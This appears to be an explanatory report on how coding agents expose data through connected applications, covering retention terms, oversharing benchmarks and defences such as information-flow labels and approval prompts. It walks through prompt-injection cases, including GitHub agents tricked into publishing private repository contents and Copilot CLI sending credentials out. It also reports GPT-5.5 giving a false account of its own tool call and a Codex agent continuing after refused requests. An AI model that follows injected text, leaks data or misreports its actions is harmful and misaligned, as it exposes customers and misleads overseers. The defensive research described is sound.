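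Anthropic approves customers for zero data retention individually, and even then may store their inputs and outputs to comply with the law or combat misuse. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that check conversations for prohibited uses. The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports in *Zero Data Retention for Claude and Anthropic* that Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 since 9 June 2026. A company with zero data retention should therefore check which model its agents use, since changing models may change the terms.

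The 30-day period also doesn't apply to every copy on a commercial plan. Anthropic's Compliance API gives an organisation records of how its staff use Claude. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, these records keep transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' machines for six years by default, unless the organisation has set a shorter or longer finite period for conversations. Sessions under zero retention are exempt, and organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health data keep the transcripts for 30 days. A privacy officer who read only the Claude Code page could wrongly tell a customer that the data disappears after a month. An employer might want the records to help investigate incidents, but they also hold any personal data the agents fetched.

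Deletion also differs by type of session. When a consumer deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from the chat history immediately and from its storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Deleting a Claude Code session on the web permanently removes its event data. For Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic runs for developers on its own platform, Anthropic keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them.

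None of these periods applies to Codex or GitHub Copilot, whose vendors set their own terms. For apps in ChatGPT, OpenAI promises in its *App security whitepaper* that content accessed through an app stays private to the customer's organisation, and it applies the same data-handling principles to custom MCP apps. This protects the shop's order from other companies, but it doesn't determine which of the shop's employees may see the order or how long each copy is kept. If two developers use different agents on one tracker, the shop has to check two sets of terms for the same ticket.

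### Queries that return more than the task needs

Much of the unnecessary data in an agent's context gets there because an application returned it. The agent needs one fact, but the available tool returns the whole record. The difference can be as small as this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 81734;

SELECT payment_status, error_code
FROM orders WHERE id = 81734;
```

Both queries find the failed payment, but the first also returns the name and address. A programmer might run the first at a terminal and glance at the result. When an agent runs it, the result goes to the model provider and into the saved transcript. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, points out that nobody reviews the queries an agent composes. It concludes that protection has to move from filtering the agent's output to controlling access where the agent builds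 the query.

In *AgentSCOPE*, Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) measured where the excess data comes from. They created 62 tasks for an assistant with access to the email, calendar, contacts and files of a fictional user, Emma. For each task, they marked which data was essential and which was sensitive but unnecessary. They then tracked the data through four stages: Emma's instruction, the assistant's query, the tool's response and the final output.

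In one task, Emma asks the assistant to tell her manager that she is ill. The assistant needs the manager's address and perhaps the times of the meetings Emma will miss, but its searches also return fertility appointments from her calendar and emails about IVF. The assistant has received this information even if its message to the manager doesn't mention it.

Across seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 24 to 40 per cent of the tasks ended with inappropriate information in the final output, and 82 to 94 per cent had at least one violation at some stage. Most violations arose because Emma's instruction contained more information than necessary or a tool returned more than the task required. Fewer came from overly broad queries by the agent.

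The higher figure depends on how the test was set up and scored. The researchers had placed sensitive data where a careless agent would come across it, and a language model judged whether each flow was appropriate. For GPT-5, the judge found violations in 82 per cent of tasks, while a simpler keyword check found them in 53 per cent. The higher figure also counts a calendar that returns too much as a violation, even if the agent ignores the excess. That seems right if a provider or an employer keeps the response for years, but the harm is clearly smaller than when the manager reads about the appointments. The newest models in the test were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and none of the tasks involved code.

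The finding about tools probably applies to coding agents too, because it depends more on the application than on the model. If the shop's database connector offers only `get_order`, even a model that needs just the payment status will receive the address. Adding a `get_payment_status` tool would help every agent that uses the connector, whichever model it runs. AC4A's separate permissions for each part of a record serve the same purpose.

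Inherited permissions increase the amount of data a broad query can expose. An agent that searches the tracker for "checkout" with a senior developer's account may find restricted tickets about fraud cases alongside the bug report. The developer would have recognised that those tickets were about something else, but the agent gets them in the same list as everything else. The access check allows this because the developer has permission to read them.

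### Summaries that reach too many people

*PrivacyFlow* (2026) identifies three ways an agent can send data from earlier steps somewhere inappropriate. The agent may give more detail than the task requires. It may write to a place with too wide an audience, such as a group thread or the description of a calendar event. It may also leave out the protected fact but include enough for a reader to work it out. For example, a chat summary that omits a customer's name but mentions "the wedding order to the lighthouse" still identifies the customer to some colleagues.

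In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often current agents disclose protected information during office tasks. They tested 12 combinations of model and agent program on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Slack, Gmail, Salesforce and Atlassian's tools. Each task included enough public information to complete it, along with protected information that certain people should not receive. In one example, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and the agent includes a sensitive background-check record in its message to the hiring manager.

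Of the 12 combinations of model and agent software tested, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked protected information least often, in 32.5 per cent of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit did so most often, in 94.4 per cent. All 12 completed at least 93 per cent of the tasks, so a developer can learn little about what an agent disclosed by checking whether it finished the task.

These rates do not represent everyday use, because Guo and colleagues first tried each task on another agent and kept only those in which that agent leaked data. They worded the instructions to encourage leaks without asking for protected data, for example by requesting a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents. They also did not show the agents the privacy rules that applied. The comparisons between agents are more informative than the rates.

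In one such comparison, Claude Opus 5 leaked data in 43.6 per cent of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, 11 percentage points more than in Claude Code. Whether an agent leaks data also depends partly on chance. When the researchers ran each task five times, Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46 per cent of tasks. A developer who sees an agent write one summary without leaking data therefore can't assume that the next will be safe.

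The type of data made the largest difference. On average, the agents leaked credit card information in 17.1 per cent of the cases where they could have, US social security numbers in 29.4 per cent, booking details in 76.5 per cent and personal preferences in 84.7 per cent. The models seem to have learned that some kinds of data are always sensitive, but they are much worse at judging whether an ordinary detail belongs in a particular message. In the checkout example, this suggests that the card number is safer than the customer's explanation of why the order was urgent.

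Most models also leaked data often when they wrote to Atlassian's applications, though Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra did so less often. So for a team that uses Atlassian's Jira, the ticket where an agent reports its fix deserves as much attention as the chat.

Crosley's *Computer-Use Agents Overshare by Default* also reports that the 15 agents in Goel and Gurevych's study leaked private information in 67.9 per cent of cases on average, with no attacker present. *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web*, from the browser company Brave, describes 1,080 runs of shopping agents on Amazon and eBay, in which instructions to protect privacy failed to stop the oversharing and sometimes made it worse. Those agents used GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, so newer models may follow such instructions better.

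When a team shares an agent, the agent can also expose one user's data to another. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen inside the system, through shared memory or messages between agents. Suppose the shop's agent saves the failed order in shared memory as an example of a payment error. A marketing employee who later asks the agent about payment problems could receive details from a database that the employee cannot open, even though nobody posted them to a channel.

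### When the connecting service is at fault

Even when a customer configures everything properly, it depends on the connector to keep its data separate from other customers' data. Asana, which makes project-management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered a bug in it on 4 June. Asana told customers that the bug could have exposed information from their accounts "to other Asana MCP users" (quoted in UpGuard, 2025). The incident involved no outside attack, and the information was of the kinds users could reach through the server, such as projects, teams and tasks.

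Lyons reports in The Register that the server was offline from 5 to 17 June and that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025) reports that Asana corrected the code and told affected customers on 16 June, and that about 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers were affected. If the bug was there from the launch, as TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* assumes, the exposure lasted almost five weeks. Neither Asana's statements nor the press coverage established that anyone had read another company's data.

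No consent screen or approval prompt at the affected companies would have revealed the fault, because the data traveled over other companies' connections. If another company's agent did receive one of the shop's tickets, the ticket would also have gone to that company's model provider and into its transcripts. Asana could not delete those copies, even after repairing its server.

The model can also cause confusion about which tool received the data. A developer building an agent program reports in *GPT-5.5 claims it's trying to call a certain tool*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that GPT-5.5 called a web-crawling tool with a shell command instead of a web address. The model then insisted that it had requested the command tool and that the program had misrouted the call. The developer's team checked and found that the model had requested the crawler.

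This is one user's report about one model in a home-made program, so it doesn't show how common the error is. The command was harmless, but if the model had made the same mistake with an order record and an outside company's crawler, it would have disclosed the customer's address and given the developer a false account of the disclosure. The program's own record of the call is better evidence of where the data went than the model's account.

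## Data exposed when text from outside steers the agent

In the checkout example, a customer wrote the ticket. If it contained a prompt injection, the agent would act for a stranger with the developer's permissions. That stranger could choose both what data is sent and who receives it, whereas ordinary oversharing sends data to whoever is in the channel.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that outside text can steer an agent because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

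Outside applications increase the risk because much of the text in them comes from strangers. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository. A crash report may repeat what a visitor typed into a form, and an order includes the customer's delivery notes. Access checks don't help much when an agent follows instructions in this text, because the agent's token is valid and its scopes cover the call.

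### Willison's three-part condition

According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft can't happen. Applied to the checkout bug, the condition looks like this:

| Connector | Can strangers write text in it? | Does it hold private data? | Can it carry data out? |
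|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket tracker | Yes, customers write tickets | Yes, including contact details | Yes, if customers can see the agent's comments |
| Error monitor | Yes, reports may repeat what a visitor typed | Sometimes | No, with read-only access |
| Orders database | Yes, in fields such as delivery notes | Yes | No, with read-only access |
| Team chat | Yes, if it has guests or receives outside messages | Yes, if the agent can read it | Yes, if any member is an outsider |
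| Web access | Yes | No | Yes, each request reaches the site's operator |

A session with access to both a read-only database and the web meets all three conditions, even though the database alone looks harmless in the last column. Willison faults MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources. A vendor can block a route by which data leaves its own product, and vendors usually did so promptly in the cases Willison collected. But when a developer connects five applications, probably none of the five vendors has tested that combination.

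The shop can break the condition in three ways, and each costs some work:

| What the shop removes | How the agent then works | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The developer describes the bug, and the agent opens neither the ticket nor the crash details | The customer's exact account and the request that failed |
| Private data | The agent uses a test database with invented orders | The failing order, so a fault that depends on its contents may not appear |
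| The way out | The agent has no web access and drafts a summary for the developer to post | Online documentation, package downloads and unattended posting |

For this bug, the last option seems to require the least work, because the developer only has to read one short message before posting it. It would work much less well for an agent that answers a hundred tickets overnight, since sending replies is that agent's whole job. If the repository is public, data can also leak through the agent's fix.

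### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the condition into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as having a person approve its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third element because it also covers an agent that a stranger's text steers into closing tickets or deleting records, even if no data leaves. Parkinson and colleagues' scheme for pricing permissions uses nearly the same three properties.

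One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can access and change production systems. It therefore must not read untrusted text, so a filter admits only material from known authors, and a person reviews anything the filter wrongly excludes. At the shop, such an agent could read tickets from staff but not from customers. Support staff would have to restate each complaint in their own words, because pasting the original into a new ticket would carry the customer's text past the filter.

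The rule also lets an agent change its configuration during a session. The checkout agent could start with web access and no private data, then permanently lose outside communication before it opens the orders database. This works well if the developer wants the agent to read about a payment library first, but badly if the order contains an unfamiliar error code that the agent then needs to look up.

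Meta warns that the rule does not deal with agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

Both rules are coarse because they classify a session by what the agent could do and ignore what each call contains. Once the agent has read the ticket and the order, a message that says "the postcode check rejects spaces" counts the same as one with the customer's address. The rules also ignore whether everyone in the channel could already open the order. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about fixed lists of permitted network addresses. Fetching a public page is usually fine unless the request contains confidential data, so always allowing the address is insecure and always blocking it is too restrictive.

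The Rule of Two can also be too lenient, because a team has to decide what counts as sensitive. If the shop doesn't classify its code repository as sensitive, the rule allows an unattended agent to read strangers' issues and commit code in the same session.

### Three cases involving GitHub

Researchers, rather than thieves, brought the following three cases to light.

The first, in May 2025, concerned GitHub's MCP server, which Willison cites as a single connector with all three elements. It could read public issues, which anyone can file. It could also read private repositories and create pull requests that could expose their contents. The exposure was possible because the agent had access to public and private repositories in one session. With a fine-grained token that covered only the public repository, the agent would have had nothing private to reveal. Willison advised users who combine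 tools to avoid the three-part combination entirely, since the vendors could not protect them from it.

The second case came fourteen months later and involved GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents automatically in repositories. *GitLost*, Levi's report for Noma Security, says that an outsider with no credentials could obtain data from an organisation's private repositories through a public one. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) says the agents had been granted read access across the whole organisation. They could also publish what they read as public comments. Cross found no confirmed misuse outside the demonstration. An agent that handles a public repository's issues rarely needs to read every private repository its owner has, so a narrower grant would probably have interfered little with its work.

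The third case involves a dispute about responsibility. GitHub Copilot CLI is a coding agent for the terminal, and its Autopilot mode lets it continue without waiting for the user. In October 2026, the Japanese security writer 三村 (2026) reported in *GitHub Copilot CLI …* that the company Adversa AI had shown the agent sending secrets to an outside destination in this mode, including a file of credentials for a production system. GitHub does not treat the finding as a vulnerability.

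The argument for GitHub's position is that the user had permitted the access. Someone who turns on Autopilot in a folder that contains production secrets has let the agent read them and act unattended, so no technical boundary failed. GitHub's bug-bounty rules follow similar reasoning for the Copilot coding agent, a related product that works in an environment limited to one repository. Reports about that agent should show it reaching something outside its assigned repository. The bounty programme also covers Copilot CLI, but the CLI runs on the user's own machine, where the user largely decides what it can reach.

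The counterargument is that the user permitted the agent to work on a task and never asked it to send credentials to a stranger. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) supports this in general terms, stating that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which specific actions someone has authorised. Both positions are reasonable, because one concerns whether the software kept to its permissions and the other whether the user wanted the result. In practice, users shouldn't count on GitHub to patch this behaviour. Keeping production secrets out of folders where Autopilot runs removes the private data from the combination.

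### How well models resist on their own

Vendors train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and some add filters that look for such instructions. These defences make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out. Jake Gold, the engineer who gives coding agents production secrets, considers the newest models much harder to trick. But *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for attacking its own models, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. Both may be right, because a model can resist nearly all the malicious instructions it meets in ordinary tickets and still fail against an attacker that keeps adapting.

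Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured how often planted text diverted agents that had no extra protection. They tested GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini on WASP, a benchmark with simulated versions of the forum Reddit and of GitLab, a code-hosting service with an issue tracker. Depending on the model, the planted text diverted agents in 14.6 to 29.2 per cent of the GitLab cases and 36.1 to 61.1 per cent of the Reddit cases. These figures include any diversion from the user's task, even if the attacker did not achieve their goal. Current models may do considerably better.

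A low rate on a fixed set of attacks can still be too high for a public tracker, where a stranger may file many tickets. Suppose each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent. The chance that at least one of 100 succeeded would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one may resist similar ones, and an attacker can learn from failures. The calculation still explains why Willison calls a product that catches 95 per cent of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. It is also the main argument for checks that don't depend on the model's judgement.

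### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the labels before a call takes effect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two-part labels. One part records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. Anything derived from untrusted text is untrusted, and only people who could read every source may read the result. Suppose the shop has four employees, and only Ana and Ben handle orders:

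| Data | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request to the agent | Trusted | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan |
| Customer's ticket | Untrusted | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan |
| Order record, with delivery notes | Untrusted | Ana, Ben |
| Summary based on all three | Untrusted | Ana, Ben |

The last row follows from the overlap between the readers:

{Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}

For a call that sends data, one policy in the research allows the call if either of two conditions holds:

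context is trusted, or recipients ⊆ permitted readers

The agent first tries to post its summary in `checkout-fix`, a channel with only Ana and Ben. The context is untrusted because the agent has read the ticket, but both recipients are permitted to read the summary, so the program allows the call. The agent then tries to post the same text in `engineering`, which all four can see. The context is still untrusted, and Chloe and Dan are not permitted to read the summary. Both conditions fail, so the program refuses the call or asks Ana to approve it.

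A permission rule without data labels, such as one that allows posting only in a named channel, would treat a harmless message and a customer's address alike. Labels let the program block the address while still sending the message, if it has tracked where each came from.

Under the first condition, a trusted context contains nothing a stranger wrote, so the program assumes that the user intended the disclosure. The model can still send data to people who shouldn't see it, even without outside influence. Costa and colleagues note that a team can require both conditions for a stronger guarantee, but this blocks more work. Their policy requires a trusted context for actions such as closing a ticket or making a payment, where the danger is the change itself.

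Even with labels, an observer who sees which calls the agent makes, and in what order, may infer a little about the data behind them. Costa and colleagues accept this because blocking it would forbid too much. Someone also has to assign the labels correctly.

### Keeping strangers' text away from the planner

In the checkout task, strict labels mark the agent's context as untrusted once it reads the ticket, so every later change needs a person's approval. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, avoids this by dividing the work between two models. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the design, which builds on an earlier proposal by Willison.

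A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the retrieved text, and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source of each value, and checks the rules before each tool call. In the checkout task, the quarantined model could extract the order number from the ticket, and the privileged model would refer to it by a variable name without receiving the number itself.

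A stranger's text can still corrupt a value, such as the order number in a ticket, but it can't add a step to the plan. The design could also result in fewer copies of customer data. Willison points out that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's machine, in which case the company that supplies the planning model never receives the retrieved records.

The CaMeL paper reports that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent. It also says that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection, because users have to write and maintain the rules and may tire of approving exceptions. Kolluri and colleagues say that CaMeL and similar systems reduce the rate of completed tasks by up to 30 per cent. They add that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, which is a serious restriction for debugging, where the next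 step usually depends on the last finding.

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. It hides a result only if showing it would make the context's label stricter. The planner can query a quarantined model about the hidden text and store the answer in another variable. It can also reveal the text, but then the stricter label applies and the rules may block later calls. A third option is to limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no. A yes or no answer to "does this ticket mention a card payment?" leaves little room for a stranger's instruction, so a team might let the planner act on it.

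The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand, 152 injections had succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, none succeeded against either agent. The rules therefore stopped the attacks, and hiding text mainly preserved work that the rules would otherwise have blocked:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
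|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, while the rules already permitted most travel actions. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

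The banking failures more closely resemble a coding agent's work. Many of those tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to block. "Fix ticket 4412" is a similar request, because the ticket contains the instructions. A labelling scheme alone cannot determine which of the customer's requests the developer wanted the agent to carry out.

The zero was also measured under favourable conditions. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, so none of the planted text was labelled trusted. An organisation would have to decide which fields to mark as untrusted in its own applications, without knowing which ones an attacker would choose.

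### Fewer interruptions with PRUDENTIA

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made label systems seem to reduce an agent's usefulness more than they do. Those studies scored a protected agent only on tasks it finished with no human help, and compared it with an unprotected agent that could take any action. Many products, however, ask for a person's approval before consequential actions. They consider it fairer to compare how many tasks each agent finishes for a given number of interruptions.

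PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES and tells the planner about the labels and rules so it can plan around them. The planner must state its next steps before it reveals hidden text. It can also ask the user to endorse a text as trustworthy, which lets it continue in a trusted context. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

With GPT-5 as the model, the agents performed as follows on AgentDojo:

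| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

On WASP, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack without asking for approval and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. However, those tasks only involved posting a comment or voting for a post, so the planner never needed to read the hidden text.

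PRUDENTIA's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed more tasks than PRUDENTIA when neither could ask for approval, 50.3 per cent compared with 42.5 per cent. PRUDENTIA also used more computing, and with GPT-4o it cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as the basic agent with labels. The researchers had not tried to reduce this cost, and the most expensive group of tasks averaged about 6 US cents per task.

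Endorsement moves some of the risk to the user. If Ana endorses a long ticket without noticing an instruction in it, the program treats that instruction as trusted and no longer stops the actions that follow from it. Kolluri and colleagues assume a person would catch such cases and leave the design of the endorsement request to future work.

### Labels for shell commands

CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA work best when a tool has a clear purpose, such as sending a message. A coding agent works largely through a shell, the program that runs typed commands, and one command can start others whose effects are hard to predict. Command-line tools can also reach the same applications as a connector, so a system that labelled only connector calls would miss that access.

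Kim and colleagues designed Flowsh to watch commands as they run. It records which files a command reads and which network sources it receives data from, and updates the label from that record. It holds file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the rules allow. A network request can't be undone, so Flowsh checks each one before sending it. If it blocks a request, the agent can ask the user for permission to try again.

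The researchers compared Flowsh with a loose sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee an action was safe. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Flowsh needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower. On 17 office-style tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 7.9 points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of 19 planted attacks succeeded, even when the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output after the injection. The test sets are small, but this last condition is demanding because it assumes the model does nothing to resist the attack.

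Flowsh also stores labels with files, so the labels last beyond the session. If the checkout agent copies the failed order into a test file on Monday, a command that reads the file on Friday inherits the order's restrictions. Flowsh would then stop that command from sending data to a server whose users aren't allowed to see the order, even in a new conversation where the order is no longer in the agent's context.

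## Asking a person to approve each action

FIDES, PRUDENTIA and Flowsh can all prompt a person to decide whether to allow a call that their rules block. Many coding agents prompt for approval much more often. These prompts protect the shop's data only if the developer can tell from each one what the action will do, and reads it closely enough to notice a problem.

### What a prompt leaves out

In the checkout example, the agent has fixed the bug and is about to post its summary in the `engineering` channel. Products word their prompts differently, but one for this call might look like this:

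| What the developer needs to know | What the prompt shows | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `post_message` | The message will appear under the developer's name |
| Arguments | The channel and the start of the message | The rest of a long message |
| Recipient | `engineering` | Two contractors are in the channel |
| Data included | The text of the summary | Some details came from the orders database |
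| Whether the act can be undone | Nothing | Deleting the message won't recall notifications already sent |

The program can fill in the middle column from the tool call alone. The developer has to know or remember the facts in the last column unless the program looks them up elsewhere.

Approval prompts for shell commands can be even harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompt to run a script may look routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

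Approving a plan at the start doesn't replace approving each action. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument. For example, a developer might approve "post a summary for the team" without seeing that the agent has picked the wrong channel.

### Once, for the session or always

An approval can cover one call, similar calls for the rest of the session, or similar calls from then on. GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex both separate one-off approvals from broader ones, as Salerno, Gao and colleagues note in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

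A one-time approval of the chat post covers a message the developer can read. Approval for the session also covers messages the agent hasn't written yet. If the developer chooses "always", the agent could post about another customer's order next month without asking.

Products define these periods differently. In the assistant for Binary Ninja, a program for analysing compiled software, a user can allow a tool for one chat, one workspace or the whole application. Binary Ninja's *Understanding Tool Permissions* recommends the chat option to users who trust the current chat but aren't ready for a wider change. But for an agent that works in the background, the equivalent option applies to every run of that agent in all workspaces, so someone used to the ordinary menu could easily grant more than they meant to.

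The developer also needs to know which calls the program will treat as similar. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, suggests a rule based on the current call. If the user accepts it, identical future calls run without a prompt, according to AgentScope's *Permission System*. Zhong and colleagues show a looser rule in a Codex prompt from a task to replace one word in one file. The prompt's "don't ask again" option applied to `sed -i`, a command for editing files in place, and did not mention the file.

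Even a one-time approval can become outdated, for example if the developer approves the chat post while only staff are in the channel and a contractor joins before the agent sends it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about fixed faults in three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover what the software then did. In the other 5, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. The paper proposes checking authority when an action takes effect, which would catch the new channel member if the check included the list of recipients.

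### Careful code review and quick approvals

Developers have a strong habit of checking code before they accept it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents whether they take the same care over the actions agents ask to perform.

Wu and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. They did not aim for a representative sample, and 64 per cent of the respondents who gave a country lived in the United States. Of 583 submissions, they removed 122 for reasons such as duplicate answers or failed attention checks, and 7 more after reading them closely. They removed another 251 because the respondent had finished in under 13 minutes, the point at which hurried and genuine answers were about equally likely according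 to a statistical model. All 251 came through social media and referrals. The time cutoff probably removed many bots and careless answers, but it may also have removed some fast, honest developers.

Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61 per cent) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other respondents, 67 per cent did so, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A company therefore can't assume that people who review code carefully also read approval prompts carefully.

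The survey covered seven types of action. Twenty-one per cent of respondents often approved the reading of secrets or other sensitive files without close review, the lowest share for any type. The highest share, 36 per cent, often did so for access to the internet, external APIs and connected tools. That type includes most calls to outside applications, such as the chat post. The shares for the other five types, which included access to customer data, changes to production settings and destructive commands, fell in between.

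A developer may have good reason to approve a request to read public documentation without reviewing it closely. The answers are also self-reported, and Wu and colleagues did not ask about lists of pre-approved actions. A developer who has pre-approved all harmless actions sees only the riskier prompts, so two developers who both answer "often" may be approving very different things.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Developers who granted their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, so prompts may get the least attention from the people whose agents do the most unsupervised work.

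Wu and colleagues also asked whether respondents knew of any security incidents, privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents. Of the 147 who did, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the 46 who did not. The first group's odds of doing so were still 2.76 times as high after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had joined the survey.

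The survey doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, because it was taken at one point in time and can't establish whether the knowledge or the habit came first. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, and the adjustment accounts for this only partly because it omits workload and type of task. Some informed developers may also prefer to watch the agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong, as 57 per cent of all respondents said they do. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that warning developers about incidents will by itself make them read prompts more closely.

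### Which access developers refuse

Salerno and colleagues looked more closely at how people decide. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They recruited participants through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong opinions about agents may have been more likely to take part.

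In the survey, 73 per cent of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees said they understood only partly or not at all. The survey figure is probably too high, because people tend to overrate how well they understand things. Interviewees were most confident about things they could inspect, such as changed files and logs. They knew less about how the agent chose its steps or where the data went. Among survey respondents, 62.6 per cent sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

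Respondents were clearer about what they would allow:

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | 98.1% more likely to grant it |
| Work in an isolated environment | 82.2% more likely to grant it |
| Access with clear limits | 81.3% more likely to grant it |
| Deleting files | 69.2% less likely to grant it, and 23.4% would never grant it |
| Access that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% less likely to grant it |
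| Sensitive data | 61.7% would never grant it |
| Email or other personal information | 58.9% would never grant it |
| Administrator rights on the machine | 56.1% would never grant it |

These rules of thumb conflict when the agent looks up the failing order. The call only reads data, so nearly everyone would be more willing to allow it. But the record contains a customer's name and address, which many of the same people say they would never share. If the prompt shows only `get_order` and a number, the developer may mistake the call for a harmless read and overlook the personal data.

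People can answer the same request differently depending on the circumstances. About 31 per cent of respondents were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 63.6 per cent checked unexpected requests more closely. Interviewees said they were less careful inside a sandbox, after a run of good results, or close to a deadline. A sandbox is a poor reason to be less careful about the chat post, because the message leaves the machine.

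Of the respondents, 47.7 per cent said they read prompts carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time, a decline that researchers call "approval fatigue". One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most requests may deserve approval.

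Refusing an action may not stop the agent from getting the same result another way. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way to do what the refusals were meant to stop. If the developer refuses the chat post, the agent might reasonably put the same summary in the ticket, where the customer can read it. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. Binary Ninja's assistant lets the user attach a reason to a refusal, but the reason is only text in the model's context, so it helps only if the model follows it.

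### Approval in 290 reports of damaged or leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, rather than surveying people about prompts. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most came from issues users filed on GitHub. The researchers classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack, and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

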